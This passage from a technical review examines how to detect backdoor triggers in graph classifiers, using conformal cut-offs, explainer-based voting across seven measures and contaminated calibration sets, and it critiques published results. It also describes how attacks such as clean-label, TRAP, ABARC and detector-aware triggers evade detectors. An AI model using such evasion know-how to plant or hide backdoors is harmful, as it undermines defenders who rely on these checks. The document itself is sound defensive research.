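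With 50 examples, the margin is 19 points. When the margin exceeds α, Xian and colleagues use Jiang and Li's rule and set the cut-off at the maximum validation score. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, but the formula (1 − x)ⁿ does.

A defender can use fewer clean graphs by assuming a shape for the distribution of clean scores. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) do this for images in *STRIP*. Their detector blends each incoming image with others and measures how much the predicted label varies, since a trigger tends to keep the label constant. They fit a normal distribution to the clean measurements, choose a false alarm rate and use the matching percentile as the cut-off. On handwritten digits with a small square as the trigger, lowering the false alarm rate from 3% to 1% raised the share of missed triggers from 0.75% to 1.85%.

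Blending has no clear equivalent for graphs, as Downer and colleagues note, but this way of setting a cut-off can still be used. With 20 clean graphs, a cut-off at the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations has an expected false alarm rate of nearly 2% instead of the intended 1%, because the defender has to estimate both the mean and the standard deviation from those graphs. Using 2.60 standard deviations corrects for this, but only if the scores are normally distributed. In Gao and colleagues' digit experiment, a target false alarm rate of 0.05% put the cut-off below zero, a value their measure can't reach. Explainability scores could depart further from the normal curve if a minority of clean molecules get their label from one chemical group and form a separate cluster of high scores.

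*IDEA* (2026), which presents a detector for AI agents that operate graphical interfaces, says that STRIP and five other detectors were published without a bound on false alarms that holds for small samples. Its experiments use a conformal cut-off for all of them. A conformal cut-off would also work for the explainability score or any other score a defender can compute on clean graphs.

### Screening many graphs with one cut-off

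A defender who screens a large batch, say 150 graphs with a validation set of 50, may first want to know whether the batch contains any triggers at all. Bates and colleagues show that combining the batch's p-values with Fisher's test, a standard method for pooling weak evidence, fails because the p-values all depend on the same validation set. If the validation graphs happen to score low, all the p-values tend to be too small. When the batch is three times the size of a large validation set, a Fisher test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm for 20.5% of clean batches. Bates and colleagues derive a correction for this.

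The defender may instead want to limit the share of clean graphs among those flagged. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by finding the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most i × q/m, where m is the number of graphs in the batch and q is the acceptable share. It then flags the i graphs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure remains valid with conformal p-values, again on average over validation sets.

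Fifty clean graphs are too few for the procedure to be useful against a small attack, because the smallest possible p-value is 1/51. With q at 10% and 150 graphs in the batch, the procedure flags anything only if at least 30 graphs score higher than every validation graph. If the attacker has poisoned eight, it will almost certainly flag nothing, however high those eight score.

### Why the detection rate has no such bound

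These guarantees concern clean graphs, and they hold even for a useless score. If the defender gave every graph a random score and used Jiang and Li's rule with 50 validation graphs, the detector would flag 2% of clean graphs on average, as guaranteed, but only 2% of graphs with a trigger.

The detection rate depends on how far the trigger raises the score. For illustration, let clean and trigger-carrying scores follow normal curves of equal width, with the second shifted upwards:

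| Shift caused by the trigger | Detection rate at 4.8% false alarms | Detection rate at 1.0% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 standard deviations | 80% | 57% |
| 1 standard deviation | 25% | 9% |

The columns correspond to the expected false alarm rates for 20 and 99 validation graphs. Under Jiang and Li's rule, collecting more clean graphs makes the detector miss more triggers, because the highest of 99 scores is usually higher than the highest of 20. A defender who can tolerate a 5% false alarm rate would do better to use the fifth-highest score as the cut-off once 99 graphs are available.

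Xian and colleagues make the general point that nobody can prove anything about the detection rate without assumptions about the backdoored data. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) adds that a detector with only samples to work from can come arbitrarily close to one that knows both the clean and the backdoored distributions only if out-of-distribution detection is learnable for the distributions in question.

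STRIP's results vary widely with the trigger. In Xian and colleagues' tests on the CIFAR-10 image dataset, its AUC was 1.0 against a patch trigger but 0.39, worse than guessing, against a trigger that slightly warps the image. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested STRIP on a version of CIFAR-10 with mildly unequal class sizes. It caught 90% of the images with a patch trigger but none of those with a clean-label trigger called Narcissus.

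Some researchers guarantee detection, but only for triggers that meet certain conditions. Xiang and colleagues' theorem requires that the trigger alter the image only slightly and keep working when random noise is added to the image. On the hardest of four data sets, their detector caught 72% of the models backdoored with random triggers below a fixed size, and the theorem guaranteed detection for 40%. These conditions don't transfer directly to graphs, because an edge is either present or absent, so there is no obvious counterpart to adding a little noise to every pixel.

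A defender can get a conformal bound on missed triggers by calibrating on examples that carry triggers. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026) does this for models trained on image-caption pairs. A first stage collects pairs that are probably poisoned, and a second ranks each new pair against them. The bound holds only if new poisoned pairs are exchangeable with the collected ones. Jiang and Li's defender starts with no trigger-carrying graphs, and graphs caught by a first detector might represent only the triggers that are easy to catch.

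### Training graphs and held-out graphs

The false alarm guarantee holds only if the validation graphs and the clean graphs under test have the same relationship to the model. Jiang and Li's test-time screening can meet this condition because the model was trained on neither group. Downer and colleagues use held-out clean graphs to set cut-offs for the training graphs. They say that clean training graphs "should align" with the held-out ones, but the model was fitted only to the training graphs.

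Suppose the model has partly memorised its training data and gives the labels of clean training molecules an average probability of 0.98, but those of held-out molecules only 0.85. One of Downer and colleagues' seven measures is the model's confidence in its prediction for the explanatory subgraph, and they treat high confidence as suspicious. If this gap carries over to the subgraphs, too many clean training graphs will exceed a cut-off set on held-out graphs. The effect on the explainability score is harder to predict, because that score is the difference between two predictions and memorisation may raise both.

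Lin and colleagues' results show how large such an error might be. They train a preliminary image model on the data they want to screen, then set a conformal cut-off with 100 separate clean images. They score each image by how much the model's probabilities change under random noise, and flag those whose probabilities barely change. With a target false alarm rate of 5%, the measured rates ranged from 1.2% to 31.2% across four image collections with different degrees of class imbalance.

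An unlucky draw of 100 validation images can't plausibly explain a rate near 30%. If the images were exchangeable, even a rate above 10% would occur only about 6% of the time. Memorisation would raise the rate, since a model's predictions are likely to be more stable for images it has already fitted, but Lin and colleagues don't test this explanation. Class imbalance alone should not cause the mismatch, because they draw the calibration images from the same distribution as the unbalanced training data.

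Lin and colleagues also wrongly treat their bound, the target plus 1/(n + 1), as holding for every calibration set. The realised rate varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution. With 100 images and a 5% target, it exceeds their bound of 6.0% about 44% of the time, even when all the assumptions hold.

Exchangeability can fail for whole models too. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) applies the maximum rule to measurements of a model's weights, setting the cut-off at the highest value from held-out clean models. Two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate were falsely flagged, scoring 1.05 and 1.06 times the cut-off. Rescaling the weight changes to a common size removed both false alarms and kept every detection in that run.

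If held-out clean graphs tend to score higher than clean training graphs, the false alarm rate stays below its bound, but the detector misses more triggers. If they tend to score lower, the bound no longer holds. Xiang and colleagues' theorem assumes the first case, with calibration scores that tend to be higher than those of the clean models under inspection.

A defender who controls training can fix this by adding the validation graphs to the training set before training the model. The model then fits them as it fits the other clean graphs, so the two groups are exchangeable again and the average false alarm rate of 1/(n + 1) holds. The 95% limits no longer apply exactly, because they require independent scores. The defender can also divide the training data into parts and score each part with a model trained on the others. This is slower, but no model scores a graph it has fitted, and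 each model can still learn the trigger from the parts it is trained on.

Neither remedy helps if the attacker's choice of graphs changes the mix of clean graphs left in the training set. A clean-label attacker, for example, poisons only graphs with the target label, so that class makes up a smaller share of the clean training graphs than of the validation set. A separate cut-off for each class would remove this mismatch.

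### A separate cut-off for each class

Separate cut-offs are also useful when clean graphs of one class score higher than those of another. Suppose clean mutagens score up to 0.7, because their label often depends on a single chemical group, and clean non-mutagens score only up to 0.3. A shared cut-off would be close to 0.7. Nearly all the false alarms would be mutagens, and a graph with a trigger that makes the model predict "non-mutagen" could score 0.5 without raising an alarm. A cut-off of 0.3 for graphs that the model labels non-mutagenic would catch it.

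The defender has to group graphs by predicted label, because a new graph's true label is unknown and an attacker may have falsified a training graph's label. The guarantee still holds, because a new clean graph is equally likely to hold any rank among the clean graphs with the same predicted label.

The cost is a smaller n for each cut-off:

| Division of 50 validation graphs | Graphs per cut-off | Expected false alarm rate | 95% limit |
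|---|---|---|---|
| One shared cut-off | 50 | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Two equal classes | 25 | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Three nearly equal classes | about 17 | 5.6% | 16.2% |
| A rare class with a fifth of the graphs | 10 | 9.1% | 25.9% |

A 1% target for each of two classes would require 198 clean graphs, ten more than MUTAG has. Lin and colleagues warn that detectors that rely on per-class statistics have the same problem, because rare classes have too few examples for a stable estimate.

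As a compromise, the defender could subtract the class's average from each score, divide by the class's standard deviation, and set one shared cut-off on the results. An average of 25 scores is more stable than their maximum. However, the 1/(n + 1) guarantee is then only approximate, because the averages depend on the validation graphs but not on the new graph.

The attacker also chooses the target label, so an attacker who knows the defence can target a class with naturally high clean scores, where a separate cut-off will be no lower than the shared one. Splitting 50 graphs between two classes therefore makes sense only if the clean scores differ greatly between them and the defender has reason to worry about attacks aimed at the lower-scoring class. Otherwise, splitting roughly doubles the expected false alarm rate for little gain.

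## Combining seven measures by vote

A trigger that barely changes the explainability score will pass any cut-off on that score. Downer and colleagues therefore take seven measurements of every graph and flag it when several look abnormal. They first presented the method in 2024, with tests on five data sets and two kinds of attack. The latest version of their paper, in IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security, covers six data sets and six kinds of attack.

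Downer and colleagues first looked for triggers directly in the explanatory subgraph, the part of a graph that an explainer marks as most important. The three explainers they inspected marked the trigger too inconsistently for a defender to find it by collecting the marked parts and looking for a recurring shape. They concluded that the marked part is only one source of evidence, and that the explainer's other outputs can also help reveal a trigger.

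Their explainer, GNNExplainer, gives every node and edge a weight between 0 and 1 and runs the classifier on the weighted graph. It then adjusts the weights over many steps to reduce a loss:

Loss = prediction loss + λ × (size of the weights + entropy of the weights)

The prediction loss is low when the model still gives the weighted graph its label. The size term penalises keeping many nodes and edges, and the entropy term pushes each weight towards 0 or 1. In the earlier version of the paper, the coefficients of the entropy terms were 10,000 times those of the size terms, so the loss did little to make the explainer keep the marked part small. Each run produces a set of marked nodes and edges and the loss at each step, and six of the seven measures depend on these.

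### The seven measures

| Measure | What it captures | Expected effect of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction confidence | The model's highest probability for any label, given only the marked part | Higher |
| Explainability score | Fidelity minus infidelity | Higher |
| Connectivity | How densely edges join the marked nodes | Higher |
| Node degree variance | How much the number of edges per node varies in the whole graph | Higher |
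| Subgraph node degree variance | The same variation within the marked part | Higher, if the part mixes trigger and natural nodes |
| Elbow | The step at which the explainer's loss stops falling steeply | Earlier, if the trigger is strong |
| Curvature | How sharply the loss curve bends | Sharper, if the trigger is strong |

**Prediction confidence** is the highest probability the model gives any label based on the marked part alone, or max P(label | marked part). A backdoored model has learned to link the trigger to one label, so it should give that label a high probability when the marked part contains little besides the trigger. Guan and colleagues use nearly the same signal in their detector, XGBD, which flags a graph when the model's loss on the marked part is below a cut-off. With the usual loss, −ln P, a higher probability for the graph's label means a lower loss. For example, a probability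 of 0.95 gives a loss of about 0.05.

The **explainability score** is the variant of Jiang and Li's score described earlier, which measures changes as distances between the model's output and the graph's label.

For **connectivity**, Downer and colleagues give a formula that amounts to

Connectivity = edges between marked nodes / number of marked nodes

The paper's prose describes a different quantity from the formula, the share of marked node pairs joined by an edge. For a four-node trigger with all six possible edges, the formula gives 1.5 and the share is 100%. In an average IMDB-BINARY graph, with 20 nodes and 97 edges, marking everything gives 4.85 by the formula but a share of only 51%. The formula can therefore make a large marked part of a dense clean graph look more suspicious than a small, fully connected trigger.

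The argument for the two **degree variances** comes from the statistics of mixtures. A node's degree is its number of edges, and the variance is the average squared difference from the mean degree. When two populations with different means combine, the variance of the mixture is the average variance within the populations plus a term for the gap between their means. Suppose a clean graph is a ring of 18 nodes, each with two edges, so the variance is zero. An attacker picks four nodes that aren't neighbours and connects every pair of them, which gives each of the four a degree of 5. The variance rises to

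(4/18) × (14/18) × (5 − 2)² = 1.56

A real graph may already contain a few highly connected nodes, and a trigger that replaces some of their edges can lower the variance. The mixture argument guarantees only that the combined variance is at least the average of the two parts' variances, not that it exceeds the variance before the attack.

It is also less reliable for the marked part. If the explainer marks exactly the four trigger nodes in the ring, they all have the same degree, so the variance is zero. A perfect explanation would then look less suspicious on this measure than a poor one that mixed trigger and natural nodes.

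### Why the loss curve needs a distance

The **elbow** and the **curvature** both describe how the explainer's loss falls. A strong trigger is easy for the explainer to find, so the loss should drop quickly and then level off, with an early elbow and a sharp bend. Natural evidence is usually more complex and should take the explainer longer to find.

Downer and colleagues found that this expectation can reverse when the trigger is small. A weak trigger barely influences the loss curve, and small differences may then point either way. A defender who looked only for early elbows would miss triggers that produced late ones. They therefore measure how far each value lies from the clean average. The earlier version of the paper gives the formula as

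distance = (value − mean of the clean validation values) / standard deviation of the clean validation values

Suppose the elbows of the clean graphs have a mean of step 60 and a standard deviation of 15 steps. A strong trigger with its elbow at step 30 is 2 standard deviations below the mean, and a weak one with its elbow at step 84 is 1.6 above it. Both are unusual, and a cut-off on distance from the mean in either direction can catch them.

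This works only if the defender takes the absolute value of the distance, but the printed formula keeps the sign. The formula subtracts one constant and divides by another, which leaves the graphs in the same order, so a percentile cut-off on the signed distance would flag the same graphs as one on the raw elbow. Downer and colleagues describe the distance as the magnitude of the deviation and report that it consistently outperforms the raw value, which suggests that they dropped the sign. The other five measures stay in raw form because their directions did not reverse.

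### From seven cut-offs to one decision

By default, the defender computes all seven measures on 50 clean validation graphs. The cut-off is the 75th percentile for measures expected to be higher in backdoored graphs and the 25th percentile for those expected to be lower. When the defender tests a graph, each measure beyond its cut-off counts as one vote, and the defender flags the graph if it has at least k votes. Downer and colleagues call k the number of positive metrics required, or NPMR.

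If each measure independently flagged a quarter of clean graphs, the chance that a clean graph gets at least k votes would be

P(at least k votes) = Σ C(7, j) × 0.25ʲ × 0.75⁷⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to 7

where C(7, j) is the number of ways to choose j measures out of seven. This gives a false alarm rate of 87% with one vote required, 56% with two, 24% with three and 7% with four. In a training set with 120 clean molecules, the defender would flag about 104, 67, 29 and 8 of them.

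Voting can still improve on a single measure. Suppose each measure catches 60% of triggers and flags 25% of clean graphs. If the votes are independent and at least three of the seven measures must flag a graph, the detector would catch 90% of triggers and flag 24% of clean graphs.

### What correlation changes

The votes are not independent. The elbow and the curvature describe the same curve, and prediction confidence and the explainability score both use the model's output on the part of the graph marked by the explainer. Connectivity and subgraph degree variance depend on the same marked nodes. Only the degree variance of the whole graph can be computed without an explainer.

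Correlation does not change the average number of votes for a clean graph, which is 7 × 0.25 = 1.75, but it changes how those votes are spread. If all seven measures always agreed, a quarter of clean graphs would get seven votes and the rest none:

| Votes required | False alarms if independent | False alarms if all measures agree | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87% | 25% | 100% |
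| 2 | 56% | 25% | 88% |
| 3 | 24% | 25% | 58% |
| 4 | 7% | 25% | 44% |

The limits in the last column hold however the measures are correlated. They follow from the average of 1.75 votes per graph, because at most 1.75/k of the graphs can have k or more votes. Measures that tend to agree reduce false alarms when the defender requires only one or two votes, but increase them when the defender requires four or more. They also reduce the benefit of voting. If the measures always agreed, the detector in the example would catch only 60% of triggers, the same as a single measure.

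The accuracy figures that Downer and colleagues report allow a rough check. In their tests with random triggers, the detector flagged almost nothing when it required all seven votes, so its accuracy at that setting suggests that about 53% of the graphs were clean. With one vote required, it misclassified 33% of all graphs. Even if every error was a false alarm, it flagged at most 63% of the clean graphs, well below the 87% expected from independent votes. With two votes required, the same calculation gives at most 38%, compared with 56% for independent votes. Measures that tend to agree would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if each measure flagged fewer than a quarter of the clean graphs.

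A defender can avoid guessing how correlated the measures are by treating the number of votes as a score with its own cut-off. With 50 clean graphs, the defender could set the seven cut-offs on 25 and count the votes for each of the other 25. Flagging only graphs with more votes than the second-highest of those 25 counts would keep the expected false alarm rate to at most 2/26, or 7.7%, if the clean graphs are exchangeable. Downer and colleagues instead choose how many votes to require based on the effect on F1.

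### Detection by type of attack

The tests use AIDS, MUTAG, PROTEINS, DBLP, IMDB-BINARY and IMDB-MULTI. The six attacks are the random, clean-label, low-importance-node, motif and TRAP attacks, plus one that Downer and colleagues designed to evade their own detector. For the attacks that use random triggers, they generate the shapes in three ways:

- the Erdős–Rényi model, in which each pair of nodes has the same chance of sharing an edge;
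- the small-world model, in which most edges are local and a few are shortcuts;
- preferential attachment, in which new nodes tend to connect to nodes that already have many edges.

Apart from the motifs of three or four nodes, triggers have up to 12 nodes. These are the average F1 scores when the attacker poisons 20% of the training graphs:

| Attack | 1 vote | 2 votes | 3 votes | 4 votes | 5 votes |
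|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Clean-label | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Motif | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| TRAP | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Low-importance nodes | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Designed against the detector | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.28 |

Downer and colleagues recommend requiring two votes as a setting that works reasonably well against all six. The highest scores on any single data set range from 0.85 for motifs to 0.91 for random triggers.

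The scores look less impressive next to those of a detector that flags every graph. Nearly half of the graphs in the random-trigger tests carried triggers, so such a detector would score about 0.64 there. If only 20% had carried triggers, it would score 0.33. In the clean-label tests, the accuracy figures imply that about 87% of the graphs carried triggers, so flagging every graph would score about 0.93, more than the tested detector did.

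This also offers a simpler explanation of why requiring only one vote works best against clean-label attacks. When most graphs carry triggers, almost any rule that flags more graphs gets a higher F1. Downer and colleagues' explanation may also be right. They say the triggers in these attacks are subtler and differ from clean graphs in fewer respects.

The best number of votes also depends on the data. In the earlier version's tests with random triggers, raising the requirement from two votes to four increased F1 on MUTAG from 0.72 to 0.91 but lowered it on DBLP from 0.76 to 0.59. A defender has no labelled triggers to test settings on and must choose the number in advance. On MUTAG, a defender who followed the recommendation would therefore get an F1 closer to 0.72 than to the 0.91 the measures can reach with the right setting.

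Halving the poison rate to 10% lowered the best average F1 only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.77 for random triggers and from 0.86 to 0.82 for clean-label ones. The attack success rate also changed little, falling from 66% to 63% for random triggers, so the attacker gains stealth with little loss of effectiveness. Downer and colleagues did not report results below 10%, although Zhang and colleagues poison 5% by default and Sun and Dai need less than 3%.

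Detection F1 tended to rise with both trigger size and attack success rate. An attacker willing to accept a less reliable backdoor can therefore make it harder to detect.

### Do seven measures beat one?

The vote was compared with two single-score detectors, the explainability score and XGBD, and it won in 32 of the 34 combinations of attack and data set that have results. Downer and colleagues claim 34 wins out of 36, but the vote lost twice, and two combinations have no results because the motif attack was too ineffective on the dense IMDB graphs to be worth testing.

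Both losses came from TRAP attacks on the IMDB data, where the explainability score alone did clearly better:

| Data set | Vote | Explainability score alone |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| IMDB-MULTI | 0.76 | 0.88 |

A vote among the seven measures can do worse than the explainability score alone, even though that score is one of the seven. Downer and colleagues had expected the vote to do at least as well. But a graph that scores far above every clean graph on one measure gets one vote from it, the same as a graph that barely passes the cut-off. If the other measures respond weakly to the trigger, requiring two or more votes discards the strong evidence, while requiring only one lets in all the other measures' false alarms.

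Some of the wins also depend on how many votes are required. The comparison uses the vote's best setting on each data set, which gives it seven chances to beat each baseline. Against the attack designed to evade the detector, its best F1 on DBLP was 0.697, with one vote required, just ahead of the better baseline at 0.689. With the recommended two votes, its F1 was 0.657, below that baseline. On MUTAG, however, its best F1 was 0.86, against 0.68 for the better baseline, and requiring two votes would still have given a narrow win.

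The measures contribute differently across attacks. Downer and colleagues counted how often each measure supplied one of the votes for graphs that received exactly two. Equal contributions would give each measure 14% of the votes. For random triggers, the elbow supplied 21% and the curvature 19%. For TRAP, the explainability score supplied the most, at 18%. On IMDB-MULTI, prediction confidence supplied 26% and the curvature only 7%. This variation supports using several measures when the attack is unknown. But two votes from the elbow and the curvature are weaker evidence than they appear, because one unusual loss curve may produce both.

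### Other explainers

The method depends on GNNExplainer's by-products, and other explainers don't provide all of them. PGExplainer and Captum's explainer each support five of the seven measures. PGExplainer trains a separate network to rate edges and has no node weights, which are needed to compute connectivity and subgraph degree variance. Captum's explainer doesn't learn its ratings by reducing a loss, so it has no loss curve.

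Downer and colleagues tested PGExplainer and Captum against random triggers. The highest F1 on any data set was 0.83 with PGExplainer and 0.77 with Captum, compared with 0.91 with GNNExplainer. They attribute the drop to having only five of the seven measures, but the explainers also mark different parts of the graph, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Running GNNExplainer with the same five measures would have separated them.

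If the votes were independent, requiring at least two votes would flag 37% of clean graphs with five measures, compared with 56% with seven. A defender who changes the explainer should therefore reconsider how many votes to require instead of copying the recommended two.

### Twenty clean graphs instead of fifty

With only 20 clean validation graphs, the best average F1 against random triggers was 0.76. With 50, it was 0.80 or 0.81, depending on which of the paper's results one uses. Downer and colleagues call the performance comparable and conclude that the method needs few clean graphs.

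The loss is small partly because the cut-off is the 75th percentile, which lies where clean values are more common, rather than the maximum, which depends on one extreme graph. With 20 graphs, a single measure's false alarm rate typically varies by about 9 percentage points around its average of roughly 26%, compared with about 6 points with 50 graphs. The difference is modest, but the rate is high in both cases, so the vote has to lower it.

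On MUTAG, the average F1 with 20 clean graphs and four votes required was 0.94, higher than the 0.91 that Downer and colleagues give as their best result against random triggers with 50 clean graphs. Fewer clean graphs should not improve a detector, so differences between the runs, or between the graphs chosen, are probably large enough to hide an effect of a few hundredths.

### Moving the percentile

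The 75th percentile is a compromise, and Downer and colleagues tested others from the 50th to the 100th. For measures that a trigger should lower, they used the mirror image, such as the 5th percentile in place of the 95th. At each percentile, they chose the number of votes that gave the best average F1 for each attack:

| Attack | 50th | 75th | 85th | 95th | 100th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.39 |
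| Clean-label | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.25 |
| Motif | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| TRAP | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| Low-importance nodes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| Designed against the detector | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.29 |

At the 75th percentile, F1 ranges from 0.73 to 0.87. Downer and colleagues say that the scores generally don't fall sharply until the 90th percentile, but TRAP has already dropped from 0.79 to 0.57 by the 85th. For four of the six attacks, their figures for the 90th percentile match those for the 80th to three decimal places and are higher than those for the 85th, which suggests a copying error.

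As the cut-offs become stricter, fewer votes are needed. For random triggers, the requirement that gave the best F1 on these collections was four votes at the 50th percentile, three at the 75th, two at the 80th and one at the 85th. These settings do not keep the false alarm rate constant. If the votes were independent, they would flag 50%, 24%, 42% and 68% of clean graphs respectively, so a defender who can tolerate few false alarms would choose differently.

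Setting the cut-off at the 100th percentile applies Jiang and Li's maximum rule to each measure separately. With one vote required, the defender flags a graph if any of the seven measures is more extreme than in every clean validation graph. F1 then falls to between 0.08 and 0.39. If there were no false alarms, these scores would correspond to detection rates of 4% and 24%. With 50 clean graphs, however, the expected false alarm rate could be as high as 7/51, or 14%, so the detection rates would be slightly higher.

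This is strong evidence against the maximum rule for the triggers that Downer and colleagues tested. Any graph whose explainability score exceeds the maximum also gets a vote here, so that score by itself would catch no more triggers than the seven measures together. Jiang and Li report much better separation, but they used a different explainer and fewer kinds of attack. Their rule can still suit a defender who wants few false alarms and faces triggers that change the score a lot.

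### Attackers who know the defence

Downer and colleagues designed an attack to make the explainer treat the trigger as unimportant. The best average F1 was 0.75 against this attack, compared with 0.81 against random triggers. The attack's average success rate was also lower, at 61% compared with 66% for random triggers. At a poison rate of 10%, however, its success rate was higher, at 67% compared with 63%.

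The highest F1 against this attack was 0.86 on MUTAG but only 0.68 on IMDB-BINARY, not far above the score for flagging every graph. Among graphs with exactly two votes, the elbow and the curvature together supplied 44% of the votes. The trigger's effect on the loss curve was evidently still detectable, even though the attack hid the trigger from the explainer's ratings.

The result is evidence that the detector survives one informed attack, but that attack targets the explainer's ratings rather than all seven measures and the vote. An attacker who worked against the vote itself might do better, so 0.75 may not be the worst result a defender can expect.

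Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Backdoor Attacks with Reasonable Constraints on Graph Neural Networks*, present ABARC, an attack on graph classifiers that changes the features of some nodes and leaves every edge in place. Its reported success rate is at least 96% on each of three collections of graphs. They tested the attack against randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly reduced copies of a graph and takes a majority vote, and Neural Cleanse, which looks for an unusually small change that sends every graph to one label. They did not test it against an explanation-based detector.

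ABARC can't change the degree variance of the whole graph, because no node gains or loses an edge. It can change connectivity and subgraph degree variance only if the altered features lead the explainer to mark different nodes. Most of the votes would have to come from the model's predictions and the loss curve, which are closely related, so requiring several votes might work poorly.

*BadImplant* also reports no test against an explanation-based detector. It reports tests only against randomised smoothing and fine-pruning, which removes parts of the trained network and then retrains it. Its attack preserves the graph's original structure and adds new nodes, which by default are joined to the original ones by a single edge. A dense trigger of this kind could stand out on connectivity if the explainer marked it. Using several target labels would not by itself defeat the vote, because none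 of the seven measures requires all triggers to lead to the same label.

The structural measures may have more difficulty with the attack in *Stealthy yet Effective* (Wang et al., 2025), which trains clean-label triggers against anomaly detectors so that poisoned graphs resemble normal data in both structure and meaning. If this works, connectivity and the degree variances should rarely leave their clean ranges, and detection would depend on whether the model's reliance on the trigger still shows in its predictions or in the explainer's loss.

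## When the trusted graphs are contaminated or unrepresentative

Every cut-off so far depends on validation graphs that carry no trigger and resemble the clean graphs under test. A defender can't be sure of either, because the set may include an attacker's graph or come from a different population. Some triggers also occur naturally in ordinary graphs.

### How much damage one bad graph does

Jiang and Li use the highest validation score as the cut-off, so a single backdoored graph in the validation set can raise the cut-off to the level of the graphs the defender wants to catch. If clean graphs score at most 0.3 and backdoored graphs score about 0.8, the cut-off rises from 0.3 to about 0.8.

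Suppose the set contains j graphs with the trigger. The defender flags a new graph with the same kind of trigger only if it outscores all j, and each of these j + 1 graphs is equally likely to score highest. Therefore

Expected detection rate ≤ 1/(j + 1)

One backdoored graph in the validation set limits the detection rate to 50%, and two limit it to 33%, even if the score perfectly separates clean graphs from backdoored ones. An attacker who can choose the backdoored graph in the validation set could give it an unusually strong trigger and bring the detection rate close to zero.

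If a share r of the source graphs carry the trigger, a random sample of n graphs contains at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For 50 graphs, this probability is 39% if r is 1% and 92% if r is 5%. Collecting more graphs raises it. A defender who wants 95% confidence in a false alarm rate below 1% needs 299 graphs, and if r is 1%, the chance that at least one of those carries the trigger is 95%.

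A lower cut-off tolerates some bad graphs. If the defender uses the k-th highest score, the set can contain k − 1 trigger-carrying graphs before the cut-off reaches their level. For a set of 50:

| Cut-off | Bad graphs tolerated | Expected false alarms, clean set | Chance of too many bad graphs, r = 1% | Same, r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 0 | 2.0% | 39% | 92% |
| Second-highest | 1 | 3.9% | 9% | 72% |
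| Third-highest | 2 | 5.9% | 1% | 46% |
| 13th-highest | 12 | 25% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

The last row is roughly the 75th-percentile cut-off used by Downer and colleagues, which tolerates nearly a quarter of the set being bad. Five bad graphs would lower one measure's expected false alarm rate from 25% to 17%, but the cut-off would still be a clean graph's score. The cut-off could fail if the defender drew the set from heavily poisoned training data. At a poison rate of 20%, the set has a 19% chance of containing more than 12 bad graphs.

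A cut-off from a fitted normal curve falls between these extremes. Suppose 49 clean graphs have scores with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and one backdoored graph scores 0.8. Including the backdoored graph raises a cut-off set at the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations from 0.33 to 0.44, which is still well below 0.8.

Neither Jiang and Li nor Downer and colleagues tested a contaminated validation set, but others have measured the effect of contamination on other kinds of data. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that the false alarm rate stays below its target under contamination if the bad items tend to score higher than the clean ones. In their image experiments, with 5% of the reference set contaminated and a target rate of 1%, the actual rate was 0.4%. With a fully clean set, the method would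 have caught almost twice as many outliers. A defender who monitors only false alarms could therefore mistake contamination for an improvement.

### Finding clean examples in poisoned data

A defender with no trusted source has to pick clean graphs out of the poisoned data. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested how well people and programs can do this with images. They gave 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies sets of 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. The inspectors missed about 11% of the poisoned images when the attack changed both image and label, and more than 86% when it changed only the image. They also rejected 9% of the clean images.

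Even the better result is not good enough for the maximum rule. After inspection, about 1.3% of the accepted images would still be poisoned, so a random sample of 50 would include at least one poisoned image 48% of the time. For attacks that leave the labels unchanged, the chance is over 99%. People would probably do worse at inspecting graphs, which are harder to judge by eye.

Zeng and colleagues also tested five automated methods that rank images by how unusual they look and keep the least unusual. Many of the results were worse than random selection. Against one clean-label attack, one method selected only poisoned images for the target class, although 90% of that class was clean.

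Meta-Sift relies on the idea that a model trained only on clean data should make large errors on poisoned data, so it searches for the split of the dataset that makes these errors largest. Testing every split would take too long, so it gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step. It repeats this with several models and randomly distorted copies of the images, then keeps the images with the highest average weights in each class.

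Meta-Sift selected 1,000 images, none of them poisoned, in every CIFAR-10 and ImageNet setting that Zeng and colleagues report. Some detectors are very sensitive to contamination in the trusted set. One bad image among 100 trusted ones reduced the share of poisoned images that one detector caught from 99.95% to 3%. When Zeng and colleagues gave the same detector images selected by Meta-Sift, its catch rates against five attacks were within five percentage points of its rates with images known to be clean.

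The method would be harder to use on graphs. Zeng and colleagues consider it reliable for about 5% of a data set, which is 100 graphs for AIDS but only nine for MUTAG. Its distortions, such as cropping and rotation, have no obvious equivalent for graphs. It also assumes that poisoned examples are a minority, and a clean-label attack can break this assumption within one class. The smaller class in AIDS has 400 of the 2,000 compounds, so an attacker who poisoned 10% of all training graphs, all from that class, would poison about half of it.

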